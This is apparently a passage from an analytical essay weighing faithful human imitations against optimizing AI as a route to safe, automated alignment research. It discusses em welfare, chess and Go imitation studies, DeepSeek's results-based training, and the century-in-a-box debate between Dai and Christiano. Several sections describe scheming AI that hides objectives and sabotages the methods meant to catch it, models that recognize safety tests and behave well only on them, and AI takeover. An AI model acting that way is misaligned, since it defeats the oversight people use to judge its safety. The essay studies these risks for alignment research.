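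Caplan worried that employers might be deliberately cruel to ems. Hanson had argued that they would rarely find pain useful, since employers rarely use it in advanced industrial jobs today. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, but ems might not be able to. He pointed out that fear of execution motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists.

Deletion is a harder question. Shulman cited a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward survival, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who holds the first view might regard being deleted and restarted from last night's saved copy as little worse than forgetting an evening. On the second view, a laboratory that ran 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed and reset them after each month of thinking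 would end 1.2 million lives a year.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that deleting the last copy of an em should count as murder because it deprives everyone else of a unique store of knowledge and experience. On this view, identical copies are mostly expendable. Dai objected that the proposal ignores how the em feels. He imagined a creature that can read the mind of another creature, which is suffering terribly with no prospect of relief. Under Aaronson's principle, the first creature should keep the second alive for the sake of its unique experiences.

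We can't determine whether an imitation has experiences just by asking it. If the reference human would beg for her life, a faithful imitation will beg whether or not it feels anything. For the same reason, its cheerful agreement to deletion would not show that deletion is harmless. An emulation's brain-like workings do give some reason to think that it feels what the person would feel. The builders could ask the reference human for consent in advance, as in Hanson's contracts, but she would be agreeing to a life that only the imitation would live.

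## Would optimizing systems arrive first or do the work better?

Even a trustworthy imitation would be little help if it came too late. An optimizing system might arrive earlier, cost less to run or do better work, but it need not have all three advantages. An imitation that takes years longer to build might still be cheap to run, and one that does worse work might still be worth having where nobody trusts the alternative. A safe design is competitive if it can match the ability, cost and arrival date of less safe ones. Taylor and colleagues, citing Christiano, warned that if alignment methods don't keep up as systems become more capable, a large gap will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently.

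Taylor and colleagues had their own doubt about imitation, which was that it might be hard to train. They gave the examples of an engineer designing a new type of jet engine and a topologist answering mathematical questions. To imitate either one, a system might have to learn a detailed psychological model of the person, which could be much harder than learning engineering directly. The engineer's design depends partly on which textbooks she read and which past failures still bother her, while a system that designs engines only needs to know what makes an engine work. They called this plausible and asked for research on whether imitation can scale efficiently to complex tasks.

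### Shuusaku and the pocket calculator

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in his 2018 exchange with Christiano. He thought it obvious that imitating someone exactly is generally harder for a machine than surpassing their skill. For example, he argued that it is easier to build a program that beats Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master of the board game Go, than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from Shuusaku's. He also pointed out that a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because the imitator needs all of the calculator's abilities as well as their own.

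The scholar's test is very strict. Suppose that in each position Shuusaku would play a certain move half the time, and the imitation plays it 40 percent of the time. The KL divergence from person to imitation is then about 0.02 per move. Over 115 moves, roughly one player's share of a game, that adds up to 2.3, so a scholar who knew Shuusaku's habits perfectly would typically reach odds of about 10 to 1 against the imitation. A second game would bring the odds to about 100 to 1. Yet this imitation might win as often as Shuusaku did, so failing the test doesn't make it useless.

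Yudkowsky concluded that a machine able to learn perfect imitation would have to be extremely powerful, so the first AI capable of great harm could arrive dangerously long before the first that could run the safe scheme. He also concluded that the scheme's builders would already have an unaligned superintelligence before they could start, because the scheme depends on that powerful machine. He had estimated that the added difficulties of alignment could plausibly add two years to a careful team's development time. Exact imitation would avoid some of those difficulties but add its own delay.

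Builders could settle for a less exact imitation, which a weaker machine could learn. Yudkowsky worried that they would have to lower their standard a long way before the task became manageable, and might end up imitating something that wasn't very intelligent, wasn't human or wasn't known to be aligned. Christiano responded by pointing to the oversight and testing that his plan already required.

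Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2023, when language models had become good at predicting human text. He argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Someone can multiply the primes 101 and 103 and write down the product, 10,403, followed by the two factors. To predict the factors, a model has to compute them from the product, which becomes very hard when the primes are large. Authors also spend days on texts that a model has to predict in one pass, and the model has to predict their mistakes too.

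Christiano accepted that a perfect predictor would be far beyond human ability, but he thought this was little evidence about real models, which predict imperfectly. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but winning a third of the time takes no skill. Another commenter added that a system with limited computing power would waste it by trying to predict random human errors, and that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that produces it.

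### Dai and Cohen on cost and timing

In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai argued that an imitation accurate enough to be safe would probably take more computing power, research and data to train than a human-level optimizing system, because far fewer possible programs would qualify and the training data would have to come from particular people. He was less sure whether an imitation would also take more computing power to run, but he gave one reason to expect that it would. With so few acceptable programs to choose from, the builders would have less chance of finding an efficient one.

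Cohen thought optimizers and human imitations were about equally hard to train, because an optimizer has to model people as part of the world, and an imitation of a household has to model what its members believe about the world. He also noted that planning slows an optimizer down once it has its model.

Dai replied that an optimizer can model people in only as much detail as a task requires. It can design an engine with almost no model of people and drive a car with a rough one. An imitation has to reproduce its reference human whatever the task, including biases caused by quirks of human physiology and by images that trigger irrelevant memories. He thought this was why reinforcement learning had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitation had.

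Cohen replied that an optimizer has to predict people in more situations than an imitation does, because it also has to consider what would happen if it acted differently. In those games, Cohen argued, the learners mostly faced opponents that played much as they did, so they could model the other players with almost no extra learning. Cohen added that an imitation can safely get a quirk wrong if the quirk is hard to predict and has little to do with the task.

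He granted that reinforcement learning needs far less for chess and somewhat less for driving. But he was concerned with an AI that could take over the world, which he thought would have to predict how people reason strategically and what would make them suspicious. Both the imitation and the optimizer would then have to model the part of a person that thinks, and he suspected this was the main point of disagreement. Dai accepted this for the sake of argument, although he still thought an AI might find a way to kill everyone without understanding people so well. He added that an imitation also needs an accurate model of human values to be safe, whereas an optimizer can be dangerous if it knows only that people want something different and will probably resist.

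Cohen turned his view into an estimate. Suppose that learning to predict people takes h training steps for either kind of system, that learning to take over the world takes h + d, and that a careful team has f times as much computing power as the strongest reckless team. If d is positive, the careful team will have its imitation at least f times sooner than the reckless team has an AI that can take over.

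For example, suppose h is 30 months of training on the reckless team's machines, d is 3 months, and f is 5. The reckless team finishes after 33 months and the careful team after 6. The careful team could instead split its machines into five shares, each equal to the reckless team's total, and train an imitation on each. It would then have five imitations after 30 months, which is how Cohen got his naive figure of f copies. He expected to do much better by training once and then using all the machines to run copies. If each copy needed a thousandth of the reckless team's computing power, the careful team could run 5,000 copies after 6 months.

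The result depends heavily on h being the same for both teams. If the optimizer needs to learn only a share k of what the imitation must learn about people, the careful team finishes first only if

h/f < kh + d.

With k at 10 percent, the reckless team needs 3 months to learn about people and 3 more to learn the rest. Both teams then finish after 6 months, and the careful team's 27-month lead disappears. With k at 5 percent, the reckless team finishes first. For work that involves no people, k is close to zero, and Cohen didn't dispute that optimizers would arrive earlier for such work.

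More computing power also doesn't make the reference humans produce records faster. If the careful team in the example needed two years to collect its data before it could start training, it would finish after 30 months instead of 6, only 3 months before the reckless team. And f may not stay at 5. As Dai pointed out, the reckless team could earn money early from optimizers that don't need to model people. If that let it double its computing power every six months while the careful team's stayed the same, it would have as much as the careful team in about 14 months.

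Dai also expected optimizers to do better work than imitations, even if both modeled people equally well. In phishing, for example, an optimizer could test messages on its own model of the target. An imitation would be predicting a person's guess about how the target would react, so it would inherit that person's imperfect understanding. Cohen agreed that the optimizer would win, but said that his plan depended on timing, not on matching the optimizer's skill. Dai suggested narrowing the gap by letting imitations consult a general prediction system to test their ideas. Cohen was happy to put a second computer in the house for this, so that the people there could show the imitation how to use it.

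### Chess programs that play like people

Chess is useful for comparing imitation with optimization because researchers have built strong programs of both kinds. In 1997, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. The first version of Maia, a program that predicts human moves at different skill levels, came 23 years later in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). That paper describes matching human behavior as a distinct goal that became apparent only after machines had surpassed people. The gap is weak evidence about which is harder, because for most of that time researchers were trying to build programs that won, and few were trying to imitate human play.

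Progress since then has been steady but slow. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 884,049 positions from online games. The original Maia predicted the human's move 51.6 percent of the time, and the paper's new Maia-3 did so 57.1 percent of the time. We can't tell from these figures how much room for improvement is left, because the same player doesn't always choose the same move in the same position.

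On this evidence, imitation seems to take little computing power to run. Maia-3 has 79 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and predicts a move without searching ahead. It also beat an earlier system that was more than four times its size and did search. Monroe and colleagues used the same design to improve Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine trained to win, by more than 100 rating points. A gain of 100 points raises a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to about 64 percent. With the improvement, Leela won tournaments against Stockfish, the usual champion among chess engines. The same design works well for both imitating players and winning games, which gives some support to Cohen's view that imitation and optimization need similar machinery.

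Chess also supports Dai's point about irrelevant detail. The best move depends only on the state of the game, so an engine built only to win does not need to model whether its opponent tends to rush. A person's move also depends on their plans and how much time they have left. In *Otter* (2026), a version of the program given only the position predicted 47.6 percent of human moves, while the full version, which also used the earlier moves and the clock, predicted 55.2 percent. Missing context does not explain the whole gap, because Maia-2 also uses only the position and has a reported accuracy of 53.3 percent after training on more games.

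The proposal calls for imitations of particular people, which are harder to make. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that Maia and Maia-2 capture how players of a given strength tend to play, not how any individual plays. Earlier researchers adapted Maia to individuals and gained 4 to 5 percentage points, but they needed at least 5,000 games from each player. With about 1,000, the unadapted Maia often did better. At 40 moves a game, 5,000 games contain 200,000 decisions. A researcher who made ten comparable decisions every working day would need 80 years to make that many.

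Imitating a new player takes fewer games when the system already has a lot of data on other players. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduced a method that starts from a set of prototype players, with about 2,500 games each, and matches a new player to those they resemble. It can adapt to someone from about 20 games. This is encouraging for imitations of researchers, but the method assumes that a new person is much like people already in its data, and the most valuable researchers may be the least typical.

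The closest test of the Shuusaku argument comes from trying to imitate the strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that Maia-3 did worse with elite players and added a chess engine, Stockfish, to help. Maia-3 first predicts the 16 moves a person is most likely to play. Stockfish calculates ahead and scores each one, and a small network uses the scores to improve the prediction. For players rated above 3000 in blitz, a fast form of chess, accuracy rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent. Adding information about each player's style raised it by only 0.2 points more. The improvement was greatest where the move Maia-3 ranked first had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. Carlson got similar results in Go.

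Being able to do an expert's calculations, then, helps a great deal in predicting what the expert will do. Here the ability came from Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human, much as Yudkowsky feared the safe scheme would require. But Stockfish didn't need a very deep search, since searching considerably deeper made little difference. The engine also only supplied evidence, and the network still had to predict the human's choice. Carlson's main result rests on 105 players. He also supplied engine scores for only a small share of moves by players rated below 2800, so the results can't show at what level calculation starts to matter.

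In his data, accounts labeled as engines or flagged for breaking the site's rules made up between 76 and 98 percent of the records above 3000 before he removed them. A program trained on those raw records would have learned mostly from accounts that were probably using machines. Anyone who wants to imitate leading researchers from their published work may soon have the same problem, although Cohen's household avoids it as long as the people inside don't let an AI do their work.

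### Language models as inexact imitations

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger defended MIRI's older arguments about AI but conceded that the institute had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. Soares recalled that in January 2015 he put the chance of deep learning leading all the way to human-level AI at between 10 and 40 percent.

Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's pessimism about imitation looked much less plausible than it had in 2018. Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" for an imitation to stay smart and good in a bureaucracy of copies. Christiano now expected inexact imitations that could do useful work and would broadly agree with people about what they ought to do. He thought they would probably keep these qualities when many worked together, though he said this was not clear. He also found it quite plausible that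 this would happen well before any system was powerful enough to imitate people only as a means to some other end.

Soares didn't think the view looked much worse yet. He doubted an AI could replicate an engineer who looks at a hard puzzle and sees the answer until it was close to being a good engineer. He also expected an AI that could fix a subtle bug in a large program to already be close to doing the core work of programming. He said he would be surprised if tools like GitHub's coding assistant Copilot improved smoothly until they could build something as complex as Twitter on their own. Another participant objected that knowing what people say they ought to do is different from doing it, and that a good imitation of people would condemn lying and also lie.

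Christiano proposed a test of whether a model's ability comes from imitating people. The model predicts the outcome of a news story directly, and then predicts a person thinking through the story step by step. If it does better when predicting the person, it has probably learned useful reasoning steps from people, and these help it for the same reason they help people. If it does better when predicting directly, it must have worked out the answer by some other means. In 2023 he thought that each method was smarter in some respects, but that having models copy human steps was the most useful way to apply them to most economically valuable tasks. He expected this to change eventually, because a good enough predictor wouldn't need to follow human reasoning.

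The models of 2022 learned mainly by predicting text, which made them good evidence that imitation could produce useful general ability. They also came before anyone had built an equally general system by training for results alone. That counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that people would need a dangerously powerful machine before they could start building human imitations. It doesn't show that the models imitated any particular person faithfully, and tests of that have been much less encouraging.

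### Training for results after imitation

The coding agents of 2026 are much closer to passing Soares's test than Copilot was in 2022. But their developers trained them first to imitate and then to get results, so their performance doesn't show how far imitation alone would have gone.

Go was an early example of how much this second stage can add. The first version of AlphaGo, which DeepMind described in 2016, began with a network that learned to predict the moves of strong human players. A copy of that network then played against versions of itself, learned from the results, and went on to win more than 80 percent of its games against the original. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. It predicted human moves less accurately than a network trained to predict them, but played much better.

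In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported a similar experiment. It took a language model that had mostly learned to predict text and trained it on problems whose answers a computer could check, without giving it human examples of how to reason through them. On a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. If every problem had been equally hard, the original model would have needed seven to eight attempts at each to solve as many.

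The reasoning also became less human. The model, R1-Zero, mixed languages and wrote text that people found hard to follow. When DeepSeek trained the finished version, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly reduced performance. This is small but direct evidence that behaving like a person can conflict with getting the best results.

Some of the improvement from training for results probably comes from making existing ability more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that models trained this way did better than the models they started from when each had one attempt, but that the original models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. Many copies of an imitation could therefore make up for some of the missing training wherever the laboratory can recognize a correct answer.

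A model can also learn by imitation what another model discovered through training for results. DeepSeek trained a smaller model to imitate R1's written solutions, and it solved 72.6 percent of the competition problems. When the same small model was trained directly for results, it solved only 47 percent. Copying a skill can be much easier than discovering it, contrary to what the Shuusaku argument might suggest. But the model that discovered the skill was an optimizing system, not a trusted person chosen for imitation.

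In practice, imitations and optimizers have both started from a text predictor. Dai and Cohen had instead pictured a race between a careful team building an imitation and a reckless team building an optimizer. DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after the general model built from the same text predictor. The company put the cost of the additional training at about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for the earlier model. Those figures exclude much of the research, and other developers may spend far more on the additional training. Still, a laboratory that has built a useful imitation has already done much of the work of building an optimizing system, so any lead the imitation has could be very short.

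Taylor and colleagues' doubt therefore looks more justified about imitating individuals precisely than about general human-like ability, which turned out to be fairly easy to learn from text. Yudkowsky was right that training for results can make a system surpass the people it learned from. Cohen was also right that prediction could come first, but coming first gives the careful team little protection if a competitor can start from the same predictor.

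An imitation has the best chance of competing at work that nobody can score reliably. DeepSeek could reward correct mathematics because a program checked the answers. If a laboratory rewards arguments about AI safety that convince its reviewers, training will favor persuasive arguments, even wrong ones. An imitation of a careful researcher avoids that pressure. For the parts of alignment research that do have clear scores, such as making an experiment run faster, the laboratory would have to either accept slower progress or use an optimizing system and confine the imitation to questions of judgment.

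## Is human-level judgment enough for alignment research?

When an imitation is used only for questions of judgment, nobody can quickly tell whether its answers are good. If it is faithful, fast and available in many copies, and its values hold up, it will reason about alignment as well as the person it imitates and get through far more work. It will solve the alignment problem only if that person would have solved it, given centuries and a large staff of similar people.

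### Research that someone can score

Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, later called a task a learning problem if someone could score the answer with less than about two weeks of labor. Much of alignment research fits this definition. Software can verify a formal proof, and a team can count how often a model lies on a fixed set of questions before and after a change in its training.

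Other questions have no such score. A research director has to decide which of five problems deserves next year's staff, and reviewers have to decide whether the argument for a system's safety is missing something. They may discover a mistake only when the system is in use, or never.

Many projects need both measurement and judgment. Suppose a team builds a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags lies. The team can measure its accuracy on statements they already know to be true or false. But until a more capable model exists, they have to judge whether the detector would also catch that model's lies, which it may represent differently. Even once the model exists, testing the detector on it requires knowing when the model is lying.

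Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), examined plans to hand alignment research to AI. In the discussion of that work, he said it was very possible that capability research is inherently easier to automate. If so, alignment research could fall behind, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose people can score 80 percent of capability research but only 40 percent of alignment research, and AI trained for results does the scored part ten times faster. By Amdahl's law, capability research then goes about 3.6 times faster and alignment research only about 1.6 times. If imitations did the unscored part ten times faster as well, both fields would speed up tenfold and alignment research would stop falling behind.

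### What AI researchers managed in 2026

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, gave AI agents ten alignment failures to fix. They included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The agents looked for ways to train a model out of each failure without making it less capable. The study measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

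(score with the method − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

For example, if a model avoided a failure in 60 percent of tests before the training and 90 percent afterwards, the method would have closed 75 percent of the gap.

The agents' methods improved safety scores while preserving capability. The best method also made the model safer in Petri, an audit of behavior over several turns of conversation, and it stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger. It did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

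The results from the audit and the larger model are more convincing than the original scores, because a method that only suited the original tests would probably have lost its advantage elsewhere. But the agents started with a list of failures and a way to score each one. They didn't have to notice failures missing from the list, or decide whether a model with perfect scores would be safe to use. Beating people's ideas is also easier than beating people who have months to test and revise them.

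A harder test of judgment would give agents an open question from an unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to assess the answer. Agents could do all the engineering correctly and still reach a conclusion the authors reject, although the authors might favor their own approach.

Chen and colleagues used agents trained to get results, none of which imitates a trusted person. The study therefore provides evidence of how useful AI agents might be as researchers, but it doesn't test the argument that an imitation is safe because the person it imitates is safe. A faithful imitation of a paper's author would presumably produce work that she accepted more often, but her approval wouldn't make the work correct.

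### Using easier research to check harder research

Carlsmith thinks we have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, though he sees many ways to fail. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both. He proposes automating a huge amount of that research, then using the results to help automate the rest, which he calls conceptual alignment research.

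Much of the early work would go into finding better ways to evaluate research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating outputs from evaluating the process that produced them. Reviewers can examine an argument directly, perhaps with AI systems helping them find its flaws, or they can study how the AI that wrote it behaves in other situations and what happens inside that AI. Automated researchers could test both approaches, for example by planting known errors in 1,000 research reports and measuring how many each review method catches.

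Imitation offers an unusually simple reason to trust how an AI does research. If the imitation is faithful, reviewers can trust its reasoning as much as they would trust the reference human's. They also have less reason to fear scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A faithful imitation of an honest researcher would not sabotage the methods meant to catch scheming, as a scheming AI researcher might.

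Longer thought can partly replace a score. Taylor attributed to Christiano the view that X hours of human labor could oversee something like X^(3/2) hours of AI labor, so 10,000 human hours could oversee about a million AI hours. This could work because the human checks only a small share of the decisions and can spend a whole day on one that the AI made in a second. Imitations could do the checking too, and spend 100 days on an argument that another imitation wrote in one. But this works only if the reference human's opinion is better after 100 days than after one.

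A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that even ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual work. The reader had wanted to know how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. A researcher who refused to do any conceptual work would have trouble deciding which number answered the question.

Carlsmith accepted that normal science requires conceptual thinking. He still thought a lot of alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of evaluating results, at least compared with philosophy and predictions about the distant future. In those sciences, later experiments often expose bad judgments before they do much harm, but someone who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

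Honest researchers can reach that conclusion without making a single blatant mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan that starts with building agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirming that they aren't scheming. It points out that nobody can measure alignment directly. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and "model organisms" (models deliberately given a flaw). If they misjudge what those results imply about alignment, their errors can be systematic and go undetected.

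Even correct findings can add up to a wrong assessment if researchers misjudge how the uncertainties are related. Suppose a laboratory has five tests and correctly estimates that each has a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If it assumes the tests fail independently, it will put the chance that all five miss the model at 1 in 100,000. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model can recognize tests and behave well on all of them. Then the chance that all five miss it is at least 5 percent, which is 5,000 times the laboratory's estimate.

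Copies of a researcher who overlooks that connection would probably all overlook it, and the five test scores alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### A century in a protected box

The clearest argument about how far human judgment can go took place in the comments on Taylor's post about why Christiano and MIRI were pursuing different research. She published it by 16 February 2017, the date of MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which appears to mention it. Christiano wanted to make aligned versions of whatever AI techniques worked best, while MIRI's researchers wanted to understand the principles of intelligent reasoning first. Wei Dai commented that he was more pessimistic than either side, partly because he thought people would need a lot of help to work out what they value.

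Taylor answered with a thought experiment. An AI puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing and acquires as much power as it can while keeping the box intact. After 100 years, it asks them what to do next. They can settle some questions about their values by then and leave the rest for another century.

Dai thought that 10,000 of the smartest, sanest and most philosophically able people might give a reasonable answer after 100 years. Even this depended on how well they could pass on their abilities, because the original members would have died. A laboratory could get the same million person-years of thought in one year by running 10,000 copies at 100 times human speed. If the copies remained faithful imitations for a subjective century, they wouldn't need to raise successors, which would avoid one of Dai's difficulties.

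Christiano thought the standard was far lower, and that even one person with a day to think would be good enough, though a larger group with more time would be better. He didn't see why the people in the box had to reach any particular level of wisdom, as long as they were "good enough to make any progress at all."

Dai wanted them to be able to solve all the important philosophical problems eventually, including ones much harder than those they began with. He also wanted them not to use the enormous power available outside until they knew how to use it safely, which would require resisting the corruption that power can bring. He asked how many people would vote to go back into the box if they still had no answer after 100 years.

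Christiano used "progress" to mean that the people in the box would become smarter while preserving their values. If they learned to deliberate better, or found a safe way to improve their own minds, their wiser successors could handle the harder questions. They would get stuck only if they reached a point where they could find no further improvement. He didn't expect them to abandon the project out of discomfort, because the box could grow into a small city and later a small country.

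Dai replied that he hadn't pictured the box as having the industry and technology needed to enhance minds. Another participant raised the more fundamental objection that part of the work in philosophy is deciding what the question is. People who think for a day may therefore define their values differently from people who think for ten years, as well as reason less well, and then improve themselves in the wrong direction.

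The answer depends mainly on whether people correct their mistakes as they keep thinking, without outside evidence that they are wrong. Suppose a group improves itself in 20 steps, and each step has a 1 percent chance of a mistake that nobody ever notices. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 18 percent. If each step also makes the group wise enough to halve the risk at the next one, the total chance stays below 2 percent. Christiano's low standard makes sense if the risk falls like this. If the risk stays at 1 percent or grows as the questions get harder, the group needs more than the ability to take the next step.

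### Whether more thought leads to agreement

Dai's main evidence was that people's beliefs tend to diverge when they can't easily check their ideas, such as with experiments or proofs. His examples included political and religious beliefs, as well as questions closer to alignment research, such as how a theory of rational choice should handle bargaining, or what a reasoner's starting probabilities represent. He thought people were still confused about such questions decades after the theories were first proposed.

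He believed we understand very little about how philosophy works, except that at least some human brains can do it and seem to make progress. Without a better account, we can't easily define philosophical progress or even recognize it. He expected that even after someone found a promising approach, it would take decades to understand philosophy well enough to build it into an AI.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2019) considers several descriptions of philosophy, including a slow but general way of solving problems, and a debate that may never end. If philosophy is only slow, running imitations of trusted philosophers at 100 times human speed is close to an ideal remedy. But if someone can find a new counterargument to any argument, a century of extra debate may leave the imitations with more positions and no better way to choose among them.

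Whether researchers disagree is also less informative when they are all copies of one person. If 20 able people still disagree after years of discussion, others can see that the question remains open. Twenty copies of one of them may agree within a day because they share that person's errors, and their owner could easily mistake the agreement for an answer.

In the 2018 exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky used Go to explain how a system's own judgment can limit it. AlphaGo could keep improving because the rules of Go determine who won. He imagined a different network that chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs but never receives the results of its games. Its builders could train a second network to immediately produce the move the first would choose after 100 rounds of computation, and continue from there. This would save time, but if the first network's choices stop improving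 at some point, the method can't get past it.

Faster human thought has the same limit. It reaches the reference human's eventual opinion sooner, but if she would never see the flaw in a safety argument, extra speed won't help. Christiano had accepted this limit but expected people to converge on good enough answers anyway.

Yudkowsky conceded that a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, but warned that things could still go wrong with it. He didn't predict that it would solve alignment, and neither he nor Christiano gave evidence about how often people converge on the truth when they can't test their answers.

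### How much philosophy has to come first

Alignment research may require much less philosophy than the people in the box would eventually have to do. One commenter on Taylor's post strongly advised against having the first superhuman AI work out humanity's ultimate values. He preferred to build the least powerful system that could stabilize the world, then use the time gained to decide what to do with the future. Dai said that if this was MIRI's plan, he might disagree with MIRI much less than he had thought.

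Christiano also tried to shrink the task. The AI guarding the box would only have to understand what it means to keep people safe and give them meaningful control over resources, not answer philosophical questions. That suggests a more modest research program for imitations, in which they work out how to build a limited system that stays under human control and leave most of ethics for later. Much of that work would still rely on judgment, but experiments would reveal many more of its mistakes.

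Dai doubted that every philosophical question could wait, and his main example was bargaining between AIs. Christiano suggested that two equally powerful groups who want to combine their AIs could build one system to secure control of the future, then flip a coin to decide which group would direct it. Dai objected that a coin flip would suit a group that values each additional unit of resources equally, but not a group whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources.

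The difference can be large. If the winner gets 99 percent and the loser gets 1 percent, an equal chance of either is worth only as much to the second group as a guaranteed share of about 10 percent, since

½ ln 0.99 + ½ ln 0.01 ≈ ln 0.10.

It would much prefer a guaranteed half. Christiano replied that the gamble might be hard to avoid anyway, because a rival who didn't mind risk could keep making risky bets until it had lost everything or could win a war. They didn't agree, and they had no experiment to settle the question. Imitations of them would presumably start with the same disagreement.

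Christiano also argued that later problems of this kind would reduce the value of solving alignment by at most about half. Let P₁ be the chance that the world learns to coordinate well enough to avoid an AI catastrophe even without a solution to alignment. Let P₂ be the chance that, with a solution, it learns to coordinate before the next fatal problem. If there were no later problem, solving alignment would raise humanity's chances by 1 − P₁. With one, it raises them by P₂ − P₁, and Christiano claimed that

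P₂ − P₁ ≥ ½ (1 − P₁).

If P₁ is 20 percent and P₂ is 60 percent, solving alignment adds 40 percentage points instead of 80. On this view, solving alignment would still be extremely valuable even if the imitations later failed at a harder philosophical problem.

Dai thought Christiano overestimated the chance of coordinating in time. Most AIs, aligned or not, would want to prevent the use of a technology that could destroy everything. But an unaligned AI would gain an advantage if aligned AIs had to wait for slow humans to think through a philosophical problem, so it would have no reason to wait with them.

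If a question would take trusted people ten years of thought, faithful imitations running at 100 times human speed could work through it in about five weeks. That would remove most of the delay Dai feared, but only for questions that those people would answer correctly after ten years.
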